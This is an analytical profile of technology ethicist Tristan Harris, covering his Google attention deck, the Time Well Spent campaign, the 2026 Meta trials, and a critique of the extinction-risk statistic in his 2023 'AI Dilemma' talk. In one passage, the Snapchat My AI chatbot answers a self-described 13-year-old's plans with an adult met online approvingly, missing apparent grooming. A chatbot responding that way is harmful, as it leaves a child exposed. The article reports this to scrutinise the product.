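# Tristan Harris: from Google design ethicist to public advocate on AI risk

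## The 2013 slide deck inside Google

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that campaigns about the harms of social media and, since 2023, of artificial intelligence. Before co-founding it, he worked at Google, where he sent a few colleagues a slide deck about distraction in February 2013. The deck made him well known inside the company and led to a new job. In a few lines of it, he also made the argument about competition that he has used ever since.

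### From Stanford to Gmail

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, learned magic tricks as a child and studied computer science at Stanford. He then started a master's degree there and joined the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the experimental psychologist B. J. Fogg taught students how software can change what people believe and do. Bianca Bosker, who profiled Harris for The Atlantic in *The Binge Breaker* (2016), reports that the students studied clicker training for dogs and asked how product designers could apply its methods. An instant "like" after someone posts a photo, for example, can turn occasional posting into a daily habit. Harris was troubled that only one of the ten sessions dealt with ethics, though Fogg told Bosker that ethics ran through the whole course.

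Harris has since defended the lab against the idea that it trained manipulators. In a podcast interview with Ferriss (2019), *Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention*, he described an app he had planned there with Mike Krieger, who later co-founded Instagram. The app, "Send the Sunshine", would detect when someone had had six days of bad weather and text a friend to ask for a photo of the sun. Harris also explained Fogg's formula, in which people act when motivation, ability and a trigger are present at the same time. A phone notification is one such trigger, and the company that sends it usually chooses when it arrives.

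Harris dropped out of the master's programme to run Apture, a start-up whose pop-ups explained terms on publishers' websites. He wanted to help people learn. In a talk at Stanford, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he recalled that he had raised four million dollars and employed 12 people before he admitted to himself that he was selling more time on publishers' sites. The Economist, one of his customers, cared whether readers stayed longer. Google bought Apture in 2011, in what Harris calls a soft landing rather than a triumph.

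Harris had first seen the attention economy at Apture. Businesses in this economy earn money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. Users pay nothing and advertisers pay to reach them, so every extra minute on the site is another chance to show an ad. Because people's time is limited, one company's extra minutes come largely from another's. Harris told Ferriss that he objected to products whose owners' share price depends on people continuing to use them, rather than to the ads themselves.

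At Google, Harris joined the Gmail team and worked on its Inbox app. He told Bosker that nobody there had an explicit goal of increasing the time people spent on Gmail. But it bothered him that the team spent months on look and feel, such as whether a message should bounce when the user scrolls, and did not ask whether email was making anyone's life better. The small design choice to let phones buzz for each new message added up to billions of interruptions across Gmail's users. After a year he was burnt out and planned to leave, but first he wrote down his worries.

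### The argument of the deck

Harris called the deck "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". The psychologist Paul Marsden has published a transcript under the title *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris began by arguing that designers had a responsibility to users, because a handful of them at Google, Apple and Facebook, "mostly men, white, living in SF, aged 25-35", had more influence than any designers before them over how millions of people spend their attention. (By 2017 he was telling audiences about 50 designers and two billion people.) He then addressed the objection that users make their own choices. He wrote that they don't always, because people have predictable weaknesses, of which he listed five, and a product can exploit these until people act against their own judgment.

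People are bad at predicting how long a distraction will last. Harris showed a Facebook notification that someone had tagged the user in a photo. He wrote that the user was really deciding whether to stop work and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook, not just whether to look at a picture. He wanted designers to help users see this before they tapped.

Harris next discussed intermittent variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably, like payouts from a slot machine. People who pull down an inbox to refresh it sometimes find a welcome message and often find nothing, and the uncertainty keeps them pulling. Harris called such products "attention casinos" and asked designers to build in as few of these rewards as possible.

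Harris classed the fear of missing out as a form of loss aversion. People who want to stop checking their phones cannot, because any message might be important. His slides showed news of a nuclear explosion beside a kitten on rollerblades. As a remedy, he proposed a product that people could leave alone, confident that they would not miss anything important.

He also borrowed the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Scrolling takes no effort, so people do it without deciding to. Harris proposed restoring a little friction and cited the example of Google's own snacks, where the company kept the unhealthy ones available but put them in jars, slightly out of sight.

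The fifth weakness was stress. Harris wrote that people stop breathing while they read email, that their bodies prepare for fight or flight, and that in this state they give in to urges more easily. He concluded that designers should aim for calmer states of mind. Marsden's transcript cites no study to support these claims. Most of the deck's numbers measure volume, such as texts sent or notifications delivered. None shows how often people regretted the time they spent or whether the redesigns would leave anyone better off.

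Harris then explained why companies did not fix these things. Successful products compete by exploiting the weaknesses, he wrote, and cannot stop "without sacrificing their success and growth". He called the result an arms race and a tragedy of the commons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two apps each get 30 minutes of a user's free hour. If one drops its autoplay and red badges and loses ten minutes to the other, it has 20 minutes to sell and its rival has 40. If both dropped these features together, neither would lose ground to the other, but a company that acts alone risks losing users' time. This is the earliest form of the race dynamic that Harris later applied to AI companies.

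He concluded that change had to come from the top, from institutions large enough to set standards for millions of people, because niche start-ups were too small. By his figures, Google set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones and shaped over 11 billion interruptions a day. He also said it had "fortunate incentives", because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives.

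That last claim matters because, if competition punishes restraint, a company can afford to go first only when its income does not depend on holding people's attention. The claim was reasonable for search but weak for YouTube, which Google had owned for seven years by 2013. Harris conceded to Bosker in 2016 that YouTube gains from keeping people at their screens.

Harris also suggested that phones collect notifications into a digest by default instead of delivering them one at a time. A user who gets 48 messages over 16 waking hours is interrupted every 20 minutes on average. Bosker cites research that people need about 25 minutes to return to a task after an interruption, so a user who responds to every message would often be interrupted again before getting back to work. Four digests a day would cut the 48 interruptions to four. They would also weaken the slot-machine effect, since the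 user would know when the next delivery was due. But messages would arrive later, by about two hours on average if the digests came four hours apart, so somebody would have to decide which ones were urgent enough to deliver immediately. The company might also lose visits that individual notifications would have prompted.

### How it spread

Harris thought Google would fire him. He sent the deck to about ten people. By his own account, 150 people had it open at the same time when he came in the next morning, and 450 did later that day. Colleagues brought it up with Larry Page, then chief executive, in three meetings that day. Page discussed it with Harris in person about a year later, according to Bosker. Mamie Rheingold, then on Google's staff, organised a question-and-answer session with Harris at headquarters.

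Accounts of the deck's length and readership differ. Bosker gives 144 slides and more than 5,000 readers, while Casey Newton, in the 2018 Verge article *Google's new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation*, gives 141 slides and tens of thousands of readers. The readership figures probably refer to different times, since Bosker describes how far the deck "quickly" spread and Newton how many employees eventually saw it. The slide counts may both be right, because Harris seems to have revised the deck at least once. The transcript invites readers to join a group of "1500+ Googlers", a line he could hardly have written before the deck had circulated. Google declined to comment to either writer.

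The sources also disagree about when Harris became Google's design ethicist. Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story* describes him as already holding the role when he made the deck. Bosker and Newton place it afterwards, as does Harris in his 2017 talk. Their order is more believable because Newton describes him as a product manager in February 2013, and in the deck Harris was still asking Google to set up a team for design ethics. Harris says that an executive who had seen the slides offered him a corner of a lab in New York, and that he chose the title himself. Bosker calls the post "product philosopher". In a 2016 essay quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Exploring the Ethical Limits of App Design*, Harris claimed three years in the role, which rounds up slightly if he left in December 2015, as Bosker reports. Newton dates his departure to 2016, but Bosker wrote within a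 year of the event and names the month.

As design ethicist, Harris tried to map the ways a product can manipulate a person and to work out what would make persuasion ethical. His answer was that persuasion is acceptable when both sides share the goal, which he illustrated in the Stanford talk with streaks. Snapchat shows two friends how many days in a row they have exchanged messages, and a meditation app can use the same feature to count days of meditation. The meditator already wants the habit, but Snapchat's designers want a daily visit, and the children who use it do not know that engineers chose the technique to get one.

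That partly answers Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to building habit-forming products and told Bosker that forbidding these techniques amounts to forbidding fun. Harris can allow them wherever the user would have chosen the habit anyway. But his test is hard to apply because, as he said himself, people often do not know their own goals, and a successful persuader gives them new ones. For example, a teenager who has come to care about keeping a streak alive now shares Snapchat's goal.

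### Why so little changed

Harris told Bosker that he ran into "inertia". Product teams had road maps to follow, and they put fixing plainly broken tools ahead of rethinking whole services. Some colleagues thought he wanted to ban people from social media, or that he only wanted fewer notifications. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, remembered "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work".

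Two years later, Messina gave Newton a further reason, which was that Google's leaders in 2013 were preoccupied with Facebook and trying to build Google+ into a rival. It was not clear that encouraging people to spend less time on Google would help. Messina said Harris had a hard case to make and offered the leaders nothing that would help them win. Newton adds that the deck mostly did not recommend specific features, so even a sympathetic manager had little to put on a road map.

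In 2016 Harris still described the obstacle to ethical design as a "will thing". By the 2017 talk he thought it pointless to ask companies that depend on attention to take less of it, and looked instead to phone and operating system makers and to governments. In June 2019 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had tried to change Google from the inside, and wrote, "I failed because companies don't have the right incentive to change." He now believed that only pressure from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers could create the conditions for change.

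This is close to the reverse of what he had told his colleagues in 2013. The deck was a pitch to his employer, which gave him reason to flatter Google's motives, so the "fortunate incentives" may never have been his considered judgment. The later view fits Messina's memory of the contest with Facebook, and it fits the deck's own account of the arms race if Google is no longer treated as an exception. Still, incentives are not the only possible explanation. One researcher in a borrowed corner, with a general appeal and no product of his own, might have got nowhere even in a company with excellent incentives.

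Until Harris left Google, his message reached mostly Google employees, and outsiders could not read the whole deck until Newton published it in May 2018. Former employees told Newton that colleagues often cited it when they fought features designed to maximise attention. Harris had asked for a team, but Google gave him a post. Neither Bosker nor Newton names a product change that came out of the deck while he was there, and there is no sign that people who used Gmail or Android in those years were interrupted any less. There is good evidence that he started the internal debate, but the digital wellbeing tools Google announced in 2018 are harder to credit to him. Although they included a notification digest much like the one in his slides, he had by then spent more than two years campaigning from outside the company.

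## The public campaign on attention and social media, 2016 to 2022

Harris left Google to work full time on Time Well Spent, a campaign for software that respects users' time. He had started it while still there, with his colleague James Williams and the designer Joe Edelman, and had presented the idea at a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014. When Bosker profiled him in 2016, he was the campaign's only employee and was paying for it himself.

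### Asking designers for better products

Harris told the Brussels audience that companies measured the wrong thing. He praised CouchSurfing, a site that matches travellers with hosts. Its designers estimated how many good hours a guest and host had spent together, then subtracted the time both had spent on the website, so keeping people online longer lowered the company's measure of success.

He also talked to Bosker about a Hippocratic oath for software designers, and compared the campaign to the organic food movement. That comparison was in some tension with his 2013 deck, in which he had argued that niche products were too small to change the market.

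His audience grew in 2017, when he appeared on the CBS programme 60 Minutes and gave a TED talk. In February 2018 he launched the Center for Humane Technology with Randima Fernando, a former product manager at Nvidia, and Aza Raskin, who had invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts as a user scrolls. The New York Times reported that the group's first campaign, run with the children's media charity Common Sense, had $7 million in funding and $50 million in donated airtime.

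### What the companies adopted in 2018

In May 2018, Google announced digital wellbeing tools that would let Android users see how long they spent in each app, set daily timers and turn the screen grey at bedtime. Apple announced similar reports and limits, called Screen Time, in June. Facebook and Instagram followed on 1 August with a record of time spent and an optional daily reminder.

Facebook had already borrowed the slogan in January, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that he wanted the time people spent on Facebook to be "time well spent". The company would rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers, and he expected total time on the site to fall.

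Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked to The Wall Street Journal in 2021 showed how the new ranking worked. Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, so four substantial comments outweighed 100 likes. People comment at length when they are angry, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more divisive to suit the formula. One memo described "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. The documents also showed that, before the change, staff had worried about a decline in commenting and sharing. Facebook had stopped measuring success by minutes spent and started using another measure of engagement.

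Well before the leak, Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018) argued that a social movement had turned into a marketing strategy, with companies getting credit for cosmetic changes while advertising still rewarded them for holding attention. On the day Facebook released its tools, Harris spoke at a San Francisco conference on the future of the web and did not mention them. The leaked documents later confirmed that Quartz was largely right about Facebook. The argument fits Apple less well, because it earns most of its money from devices and loses little when someone closes Instagram.

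### Whether the tools work

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested time limits in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. The researchers installed an app that recorded use, and let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on other apps. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day on a set of tempting services that included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, without being paid to cut down.

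The researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut during a three-week period. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during that period and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks afterwards, which suggests that social media use is partly habit. From both results, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. Unlike the 22-minute figure, this estimate depends on their economic model.

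The result bears on Nir Eyal's main objection to Harris, which is that engaging design is simply good design and that people adapt to new temptations. In *Indistractable* (2019), he compared this adaptation to the spread of social norms against smoking. The experiment supports him in part, since adults who got a usable tool used it. But it also suggests that they would rather have avoided close to a third of their social media use, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement shows what people want. Eyal's argument is weaker still for children, who have had less time to adapt and do not choose the norms around them.

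Noah Castelo and colleagues tested a much stronger intervention in a trial published in 2025. They asked 467 adults to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while leaving calls, texts and computers available. In the group that went first, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Sustained attention, mental health and well-being all improved on average. The researchers also reported that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three, but about 88 per cent would do so if the scores were unrelated and each rose or fell at random. Participants knew they were receiving the treatment, and only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days.

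In a 2023 review of digital self-control tools, Alberto Monge Roffarello and Luigi De Russis pooled earlier experiments and found a small to medium reduction in the use of distracting apps and sites. They called for longer studies because most existing ones could not show whether the benefit lasts.

All these studies recruited people willing to try a tool, and most phone owners never try one. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta, Facebook's parent company, made this point to a jury in August 2026 by comparing optional safety settings to an air bag that drivers have to turn on every time they get into the car. Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected at the same trial when a lawyer dwelt on how few young users had turned on the app's reminder to take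 a break. Béjar's explanation is consistent with limits having more effect on volunteers than the 2018 tools seem to have had on everyone else, though neither man's testimony is a controlled test.

### Asking lawmakers to change incentives

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued in *Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself*, published in The Guardian in May 2018, that humane design would leave the companies' power intact even if its tools were stronger. They said Facebook could accept users spending fewer minutes on the site if it learned more from each minute and sold each one for more. They wanted the public to have a say in who owns and controls the platforms, and did not think kinder designers could substitute for that.

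In April 2019 Harris's Center for Humane Technology introduced the phrase "human downgrading" for shorter attention spans, loneliness, polarisation, conspiracy theories and worse mental health, which it considered parts of one system. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that June, Harris argued that these harms reinforce one another. People with less attention to spare, he said, write shorter messages about complicated problems, short messages invite outrage, and outrage travels further. He described companies as competing in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", moving from pull-to-refresh rewards and infinite scroll to counts of followers and likes, and then to algorithms that predict which video will keep a viewer watching.

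Harris proposed using fiduciary law, which obliges a lawyer, for example, to act in a client's interest. He reasoned that platforms know far more about their users than users know about them, so the law should not treat the two as equal parties to a contract. A company could not easily meet this duty while advertisers paid it to hold users' attention. Because the law would bind every platform, none would lose users to a less scrupulous rival. The proposal therefore addresses the problem he had identified in 2013 much better than an appeal to designers does. It still falls short of what Tarnoff and Weigel wanted, because the same companies would own the platforms.

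Harris analysed incentives more carefully than he handled evidence. He told the senators that "high depressive symptoms" among teenage girls had risen 170 per cent between 2010 and 2017, and attributed a mental health crisis to constant visibility online. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in those years. He also treated so many harms as parts of one system that his theory became hard to test, because almost any bad trend could count in its favour.

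In July 2019, a month after the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban infinite scroll and autoplay on social media, but it never came to a vote. Harris testified again in January 2020, to a House subcommittee. Congress did not create the duty he had asked for.

### *The Social Dilemma*

The campaign reached its largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a film by Jeff Orlowski that Netflix released in September 2020. Viewers in 38 million homes watched it in its first 28 days. Harris is the central figure among the interviewees, most of whom are former employees of technology companies. Orlowski intercut the interviews with a fictional story about a teenage boy whose feed draws him into an extremist movement. One actor plays the three algorithms that control the boy's feed from a room full of screens.

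Techdirt, a blog on technology policy, objected that the filmmakers asserted causes they had not established, and condemned manipulation while practising it. The first charge is fair. In the film, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt presents figures showing that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls aged ten to 14 had risen 189 per cent since 2009. The rise coincided with the spread of social media, but that does not show that social media caused it. The figure Harris gave the Senate has the same weakness.

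Better evidence came in 2022 from Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook had opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which let them compare students' mental health before and after it arrived. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, a small but real effect. Yet Facebook in those years had few of the features the film blames, and the researchers thought the most likely explanation was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The study therefore supports the claim that social media can do harm, but not the film's account of how.

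Harris's test for manipulation is whether the persuader and the audience share a goal. People who watch a film warning about social media presumably want to be warned, and they can see that the man in the control room is an actor. But they also want an accurate picture, and a villain who studies one boy and schemes against him poorly represents software that ranks posts by predicted response.

Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, was more concerned with who gets to speak. In *The Prodigal Techbro*, published six months before the film reached Netflix, she compared repentant technology executives to the prodigal son, who is welcomed home with a feast after wasting his inheritance. Activists who had warned about the same companies for years, and had never taken their money, got no such welcome. She counted Harris among the repentant, wished him well, and asked that the activists receive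 even a quarter of the attention.

The film's reception supports Farrell's argument. Elizabeth Pankova wrote in The New Republic that "none of the information in the film is particularly new", and that the film worked because remorseful insiders were delivering it. Orlowski included outside critics, such as the scholar Shoshana Zuboff and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, but he built the film around the insiders. Harris may have taken attention away from earlier critics, drawn in viewers who would never have heard of them, or both, and Farrell offered no way to measure this. Insiders can add first-hand knowledge, which became useful in court.

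### The 2026 trials

Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people harmed by social media had little prospect of winning a lawsuit. In 2026 several plaintiffs avoided this obstacle by suing over design. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately challenged how Meta designed and maintained its products, rather than suing the company as a publisher. Harris had been drawing a similar distinction since 2013.

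The Los Angeles case gave the campaign its most direct support. The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley, said she started using social media at six and that her depression, suicidal thoughts and body image problems grew worse after she became hooked. Meta and Google replied that this oversimplified adolescent mental health, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Scientific American reported that in March the jury found both companies negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, found that they had failed to warn users, and awarded $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

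Raskin testified in the other trial, in New Mexico, where he told the jury on 26 February that he could not stop using infinite scroll even though he had invented it and understood the psychology behind it. Swift (2026) noted in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey* that he mostly avoided the word "addiction". Zuckerberg, in recorded testimony, accepted that "problematic use" existed but rejected the term "addiction". According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal* (2026), Raskin appeared as a fact witness. He could therefore describe what he had built and seen, but only the expert witnesses could say whether such features had damaged teenagers' health.

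The New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The verdict concerned how Meta had misled the public about children's safety, so it offers little evidence on whether infinite scroll harms anyone. Judge Bryan Biedscheid took up that broader question in a second phase of the trial. Dinzeo and Swift (2026) report in *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation* that an expert for Meta found significant flaws in the state's evidence. In August the judge nonetheless ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

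The judge refused, however, to make Meta remove infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought that changing such industry-wide features at one company could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage and might breach Section 230 or the First Amendment (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He left such changes to legislators and the executive. He had thus accepted a version of Harris's race dynamic, but as a reason not to order the changes.

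The judge ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, or about three hours a day. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* adds that these measures cover only New Mexico, have no deadline and face an appeal. The state's two awards total $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

A much larger settlement followed on 26 August, days into a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Teenagers get a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts on teenagers' posts. The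 time limit resembles the optional timers of 2018 but is on by default, the change Béjar had called for.

According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta made about $5 billion of its settlement payment, along with tighter limits on use, conditional on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under equivalent obligations. Meta told TikTok and YouTube in an open letter that "we cannot do it alone". Companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but Harris had been telling them the same thing.

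Sources differ on whether the Meta settlement curbs infinite scroll. Fortune (2026) says it does, but Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms do not address it. King is probably right, since the summary by EPIC, a privacy group, includes an option to disable autoplay but nothing similar for scrolling. EPIC also notes that many of the terms repeat existing state laws or tools Meta already claimed to offer. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that other critics object that the states won concessions no legislature or court could constitutionally have imposed.

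On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in March, Harris and Raskin had discussed the verdicts as a possible equivalent of the tobacco cases of the 1990s. The comparison fits the legal pressure but not yet the science. By the 1990s nobody could seriously dispute that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas research on social media and teenagers is still mixed, and some studies find that moderate users report higher well-being than non-users. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the August settlement, which leaves the question of causation open. A second Los Angeles trial might have added to the evidence, but Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection in the autumn. The remaining findings are a jury's about one young woman and a judge's about one state, and Meta is contesting both.

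It is too early to know whether teenagers are better off. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Harris's contribution to the outcome is also hard to isolate. Kaley's lawyers called the apps a "digital casino", and Harris had written of "attention casinos" in 2013, but by 2026 the comparison was common. Raskin was one of scores of witnesses in Santa Fe, and state attorneys general brought the cases that forced Meta to pay. The clearest evidence that the campaign influenced a company is still Zuckerberg's use of its slogan in 2018, although the change he used it to describe made content on Facebook angrier.

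## The AI Dilemma talk of March 2023 and its claims

Harris and Raskin turned to AI three years before the social media trials. On 9 March 2023 they gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to an invited audience in San Francisco, where Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, five days after the talk. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they also presented their slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York and Washington.

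### The argument

According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris began by imagining a 1944 phone call from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told him that the world was about to change, that the change was coming in a dangerous way, and that he needed outside help. Harris explained that Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people, many of them in the AI industry. He named none of them, presumably to protect their jobs, so the audience could not tell how many there were, what they had seen or how accurately he was conveying their views.

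Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

Raskin followed with three rules of technology. A new technology brings new responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras made a right to privacy necessary. If the technology confers power, it starts a race, which ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it. The last two rules restate the race dynamic from Harris's 2013 deck, with AI companies in place of apps.

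Harris and Aza Raskin called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because an algorithm picks each post to keep someone scrolling, and said that humanity had lost. They said second contact had begun with generative models, which produce text, images and sound. Harris thought there was still time to act, because these models had not yet become entangled with elections, childhood and the economy as social media had.

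Raskin expected rapid progress because researchers in separate fields had, since 2017, been adopting the same design, the transformer, which learns by predicting missing pieces of a sequence. Researchers can treat an image, a sound or a brain scan as a sequence, so an advance in one field quickly helps the others. He and Harris named the new systems "Gollems", after the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore, because the systems had emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as engineers make a model larger.

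Harris then described a race to deploy AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. He expected companies to compete next in a "race to intimacy", which would be won by the company whose chatbot became a user's closest confidant.

The talk's most concrete evidence was a test of My AI, a chatbot Snapchat had just added to its app. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and told the chatbot about a romantic trip with someone 18 years older, whom the child had met on Snapchat. The chatbot replied that it sounded like fun. When Raskin mentioned plans to have sex for the first time, the chatbot advised waiting until ready and practising safe sex, but also suggested candles or music. The conversation showed that Snapchat had released a product to teenagers that could miss an obvious case of grooming, though one conversation cannot show how often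 this happened. Families later sued over far worse conversations with companion chatbots.

Harris and Raskin mainly asked companies to slow the public deployment of large language models. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said. He wanted developers to prove a system safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. Raskin also relayed proposals that developers check who their customers are before giving them a new model and pay for any damage caused by a model they release or let leak. Harris and Raskin answered the objection that China would get ahead by saying that Chinese developers were copying American releases, so slower releases would slow China too.

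They also told the audience that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI more capable than people improves itself and kills everyone in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Yet Harris had opened with the talk's most frightening statistic, which was about that kind of outcome. Their main request was meant to address the harms they went on to describe, such as voice-cloning scams, automated hacking and manufactured intimacy, which are serious but would not cause human extinction.

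### "Half of AI researchers"

The figure comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey received 738 replies, from 17 per cent of those invited. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, examined the anonymised data for Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and found that only 162 people had answered the question Harris quoted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that 81 of them had put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Weiss-Blatt called it a stretch to present the answers of 81 people as the view of half of a field of hundreds of thousands.

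The small number is less damaging than it looks, because the 162 did not choose the extinction question out of interest. AI Impacts had too many questions for any one person, so it distributed them at random, according to its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. For a random sample of that size, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The 83 per cent who never replied to the survey are a bigger problem, because they may have been less worried than those who did.

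Harris also simplified the question. AI Impacts had asked about the chance that losing control of AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline, and of those outcomes he mentioned only extinction. A separate group of 149 respondents was asked about the chance that AI advances would cause the same outcome by any route. That chance cannot logically be smaller, because losing control of AI is one such route, but the median answer was 5 per cent, against 10 per cent for loss of control. The wording apparently influenced the answers, and Harris quoted the higher figure.

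*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The median answer to the question about losing control was again 10 per cent, from 661 people, and the median for the broader question was again 5 per cent, from 1,321 people. Harris's figure was therefore the same in a sample four times as large, but only for the question he chose. Across three versions of the extinction question, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. On a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023.

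Weiss-Blatt also objected that AI Impacts took money from organisations already worried about extinction, and that Katja Grace, who led the survey, shares the worry. This is a good reason to examine the survey's wording closely, but a weaker reason to dismiss the answers, which came from other people. AI Impacts had also made the data available, which allowed Weiss-Blatt to analyse it.

Only 15 per cent of those invited took the follow-up survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard. A calculation in AI Impacts' *FAQ* shows that the medians would barely change even if the least worried people had abandoned the survey partway through, but Mitchell's point was about people who never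 started it. Self-selection can have a large effect. When researchers asked the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard nearly the same question, the average answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent in the follow-up survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons, along with differences in wording and date.

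A newer survey seems to contradict Harris. A team at University College London questioned 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9 per cent saw more risks. Karanam, writing for the team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the results suggest that researchers are not concerned about this threat. But those percentages cannot settle the matter, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still fear a small chance of disaster. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48 per cent of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent.

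Harris's plane comparison makes an important point, which is that a ten per cent risk sounds small, yet people would never accept it with their lives. But aircraft engineers judge a single flight using test results and crash records, whereas the AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, over an unlimited period. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Their forecasts also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimated date by which machines would probably outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In one respect, though, the comparison understates Harris's concern, because passengers can refuse to board a plane but nobody can opt out of a world with advanced AI.

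An accurate version of Harris's claim would still have been alarming. About half of the researchers who answered one survey question saw at least a 10 per cent chance that losing control of AI would eventually cause extinction or something comparably bad.

The Center for Humane Technology responded to objections in a podcast episode, *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (11 May 2023). Harris and Raskin disputed five beliefs: that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that rapid release is the only way to make it safe, that competition with China rules out slowing down, that AI is just a tool, and that the main danger comes from bad actors. None of these beliefs is about the survey. They answered the last one by arguing that the biggest risk lay in ordinary uses of AI that speed up existing harms. This argument fits most of the talk, but it makes the extinction figure an even odder choice for the opening.

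### How the other claims have aged

Raskin showed the audience models that could not do arithmetic at one size but could at a larger one. In another of his examples, a model trained to answer questions in English began answering them in Persian once it was big enough. He said nobody could predict these jumps. Weiss-Blatt also criticises a similar claim by Google about Bengali.

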